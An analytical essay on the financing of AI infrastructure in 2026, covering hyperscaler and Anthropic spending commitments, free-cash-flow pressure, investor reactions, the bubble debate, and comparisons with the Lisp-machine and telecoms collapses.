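Outside partners can also pay for the buildings. Meta owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion. It has agreed to contribute its share, about $8 billion, and to start paying rent in 2028 and 2029. Its partners provide the other $33 billion, which doesn't count as Meta's capital expenditure. Meta's total spending on AI is therefore somewhat larger than its budget shows, but it will pay part of the cost later.

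Alphabet has made even larger commitments. At the end of September it had agreed to future purchases of $924 billion and had $152 billion of other obligations, mainly leases that hadn't started. The total is more than five times its 2026 capital expenditure. Some of the commitments run beyond 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). The commitments cover energy and inventory as well as new data centres, but they will make it harder for Alphabet to cut its spending quickly.

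### Forecasts for 2027

In July, Reuters compiled analysts' estimates for the four hyperscalers and Oracle in *Analysis-AI investment boom puts Big Tech’s free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, 2026). The analysts expected annual operating cash flow to rise by $340 billion between 2025 and 2027 and annual capital expenditure to rise by $534 billion, which would reduce annual free cash flow by $194 billion.

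More recent forecasts are gloomier. S&P Global Ratings, quoted by 第一财经, expects negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 for a group of six companies that also includes SpaceX, with a recovery by 2029. Prior (2026), in *Negative $200 Billion Free Cash Flow Projection Sends Tech Into Freefall*, cites a projected combined deficit of nearly $200 billion over twelve months. Gerut reports that Alphabet's capital expenditure alone is expected to rise from about $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027.

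These forecasts could easily be wrong. Analysts raised their estimate of the five companies' 2026 capital expenditure from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

### How investors reacted

Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% on 29 October, the day after it published its results. It was their largest one-day fall since the company went public and removed about $500 billion of market value. Amazon's shares fell 7% after its results, and Meta's had fallen 7% the week before. Microsoft's shares rose about 2% in after-hours trading when it reported positive free cash flow and faster cloud growth. The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026) describes a widening financial divide among the biggest AI spenders.

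Investors were worried about more than cash. Mark Schilsky, a technology specialist at JPMorgan, thinks they care much more about earnings per share than about free cash flow. Google Search revenue grew 12%, below the 15% analysts had expected, and some investors fear that AI answers are replacing searches that bring in advertising. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) makes the same point. Part of Microsoft's advantage was luck, because late deliveries kept its spending about $5 billion below plan.

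Meta and Alphabet shareholders can't outvote the founders, but a lower share price now affects what the companies can build. To raise a fixed sum by selling shares after a 12.6% fall, Alphabet would have to sell about 14% more of them. A company that pays for everything from its own profits can ignore its share price for longer. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) points out that Meta still has some protection because it holds over $82 billion in cash and securities.

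### Anthropic's commitments

Frontier labs have no advertising business to pay for their research. Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 from $1.4 billion a year earlier, Fortune reported from a securities filing in November. After an operating profit in the second quarter, it had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors could convert into shares.

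Anthropic's operating loss of about 3% of revenue is small for a company growing this quickly. The bigger risk is its future spending commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The roughly $81 billion it raised when it went public on 19 November would cover 9% of them.

If Anthropic had to pay the $895 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year. At its third-quarter rate, it takes in only $68 billion a year, and it has other costs as well. Its revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, and another quarter of the same growth would raise that rate to $100 billion a year. If growth stopped, Anthropic would need to renegotiate its contracts or keep finding new investors.

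Investors have not yet settled on a price for Anthropic's shares. The company sold them at $83 each, and they rose 17% on the first day, fell below $83 within a week and were about 45% above the sale price by 4 December. A lab that has to raise money frequently could get very different terms depending on the week.

### The argument that this is a bubble

One reason to suspect a bubble is that suppliers are investing in some of their own customers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of extra revenue, but in effect it has exchanged chips for part of the lab. In November 2025, NVIDIA agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, which uses NVIDIA's chips. Prior reports that NVIDIA and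 Google also bought shares alongside Anthropic's public offering.

Such deals can be good investments for the chipmaker if the lab succeeds, but if it fails, the chipmaker loses the value of its shares and one of its largest customers at the same time. The deals also make the chipmaker's sales look like better evidence of demand than they are.

Chips also wear out or become outdated much sooner than buildings. About 75% of Microsoft's capital expenditure in the third quarter went on short-lived assets such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier, 凤凰网 reports. Microsoft can start earning money from chips quickly, but it will need to replace them within a few years. If prices for computing fall sharply before then, it may never recover their cost.

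Finally, several more years of rising budgets would pay off only if revenue from AI kept growing at an exceptional rate.

Defenders of the spending reply that customers want more computing than the companies can supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers are "gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio). Cloud revenue is growing quickly at the three largest providers. Nor is Amazon simply running out of money, since its operating cash flow rose 29% in a year, to $168.3 billion.

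The companies have sold much of their capacity in advance. Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted revenue that it has yet to earn, up 73% in a year, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). With Amazon's $578 billion of unfilled cloud orders, the total is about $1.26 trillion, more than three times the two companies' capital expenditure for 2026.

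However, a contract brings in revenue only if the customer can pay. In January 2026, Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its contracted revenue. OpenAI expects to lose money this year and depends on investors to meet its commitments. The orders are therefore good evidence that people want AI, but weaker evidence that someone can pay for all of it. The main danger is probably that labs have ordered more computing than their customers and investors will pay for, not that demand will disappear.

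### Two earlier collapses

By 1985, companies were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI, most of it on in-house departments, according to Daniel Crevier's history of the field. They mainly wanted expert systems, which apply rules that programmers have collected from human specialists. Some worked well. One that checked orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment saved the company an estimated $40 million a year. But many expert systems were expensive to update and failed in situations their rules didn't cover.

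Many of these programs ran on computers designed for the programming language Lisp. The market for those machines, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could do the same work for less. Hundreds of AI companies closed or were sold over the next few years.

Some of the work continued. Companies kept using rule-based programs inside ordinary business software, usually without calling them AI. Cyc, the database of common-sense knowledge, also survived. Universities and a few corporate laboratories carried on research into neural networks, which had received little of the money during the boom but proved to be the most valuable research of the period. Yann LeCun joined Bell Labs in 1988, and by the late 1990s his networks were reading more than 10% of the cheques written in the United States.

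The telecoms boom of the late 1990s was much larger and left more behind. Companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but some of them believed it was doubling every hundred days. Between 2000 and 2003, capital spending by American telecoms companies fell by roughly half. Telecoms shares lost about $2 trillion in value, and WorldCom's bankruptcy in 2002, with $107 billion of assets, was then the largest in American history.

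Lucent, which owned Bell Labs, had promised about $8 billion of loans and guarantees to help customers buy its equipment. When customers failed, it lost the sales and some of the money it had lent. Its revenue fell from $21.3 billion in 2001 to $8.5 billion in 2003, and its R&D expense fell by nearly the same proportion, from $3.5 billion to $1.5 billion.

The fibre survived, and new owners bought networks for a small fraction of what they had cost to build. Google and other companies later acquired unused cable. Cheap capacity helped online video and cloud computing grow. After a similar collapse in AI, buyers could get data centre buildings and power connections cheaply too. But most of the money goes on servers and networking equipment, which would be worth very little after ten years.

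The hyperscalers are in a stronger position than either group because they have large profits from other businesses, which Lucent's failing customers lacked. A collapse would be more likely to bankrupt labs, smaller cloud companies and some of their lenders than Microsoft or Alphabet.

### What could redirect the money

If revenue growth slowed, the hyperscalers would probably cut construction first, because it costs far more than research. When Meta cut capital expenditure in 2023, after its revenue had fallen, its R&D expense still rose from $35.3 billion to $38.5 billion. But it also disbanded a team that used language models to predict protein shapes. A company can therefore drop the projects furthest from its products even while its total research spending rises.

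So far, Meta has not cut R&D in response to tighter cash. Its R&D expense rose 32% to $20.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when its free cash flow turned negative, according to Who Reports Today's *Meta Platforms (META) earnings date & Q3 2026 results* (2026). That figure includes product development and depreciation, so it doesn't show that long-horizon research is safe from cuts.

Higher borrowing costs would affect the companies very differently. An extra percentage point of interest on $100 billion of debt costs $1 billion a year, which Alphabet could easily afford. Oracle is more exposed. Its capital expenditure was 174% of its operating cash flow last year, and its shares had fallen about 41% in 2026 by 20 November. It would have to slow construction because it has little else to cut, with buybacks already down to about $200 million a year.

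At a frontier lab, spending cuts would probably hit research first. A lab has to keep answering customers' requests to earn revenue, but it can postpone experiments. OpenAI spent most of its 2024 compute budget on research and development, so it couldn't have made a large saving anywhere else. Long-horizon research also lacks demonstrable returns, and Gibson (2026), in *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence*, reports a warning from the research firm GlobalData that companies may have to favour projects that have them.

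Cheaper algorithms could reduce the need for data centres without harming research. When DeepSeek's inexpensive models attracted attention in January 2025, NVIDIA lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, but the hyperscalers still increased their budgets that year. If each task needs a tenth of the computing, customers must run ten times as many tasks to keep the same chips busy. So far, they have been willing to run many more. Amazon reported that the amount of text models handled on its Bedrock service grew almost 17-fold in a year. Meta expects to make its Muse model more than ten times cheaper to run within a year and is still expanding its data centres. The makers of Lisp machines lost their market when cheaper computers could do the same work. If demand for AI stopped keeping up with gains in efficiency, construction would be the obvious thing to cut.

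Local opposition also affects construction first. In November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted, Political Wire reported. Companies can build elsewhere, but delays would leave labs with less computing to divide between customers and research. Microsoft has already had to take scarce chips from its own AI teams to supply OpenAI, so a construction ban could slow research too.

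Laws about AI models are more likely to affect research than construction. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and requires the large developers to publish their safety plans. Its fines of up to $1 million per violation are too small to change a budget of billions. A law that limited the size of training runs would matter much more, though companies could still use the chips to serve customers.

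The labs' own safety concerns would have a similar effect. Axios reported in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely, and that some think training should stop. If the labs agreed to slow down, they would presumably limit training of their most capable models first. They would also have less reason to fear falling behind a rival, a fear that has driven much of the spending.

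The hyperscalers' budgets show little sign of this and are still rising. Demand for existing products could sustain construction for some time. But the labs have ordered computing capacity expecting to keep selling better models, and a long pause in improvement would make those orders harder to pay for.
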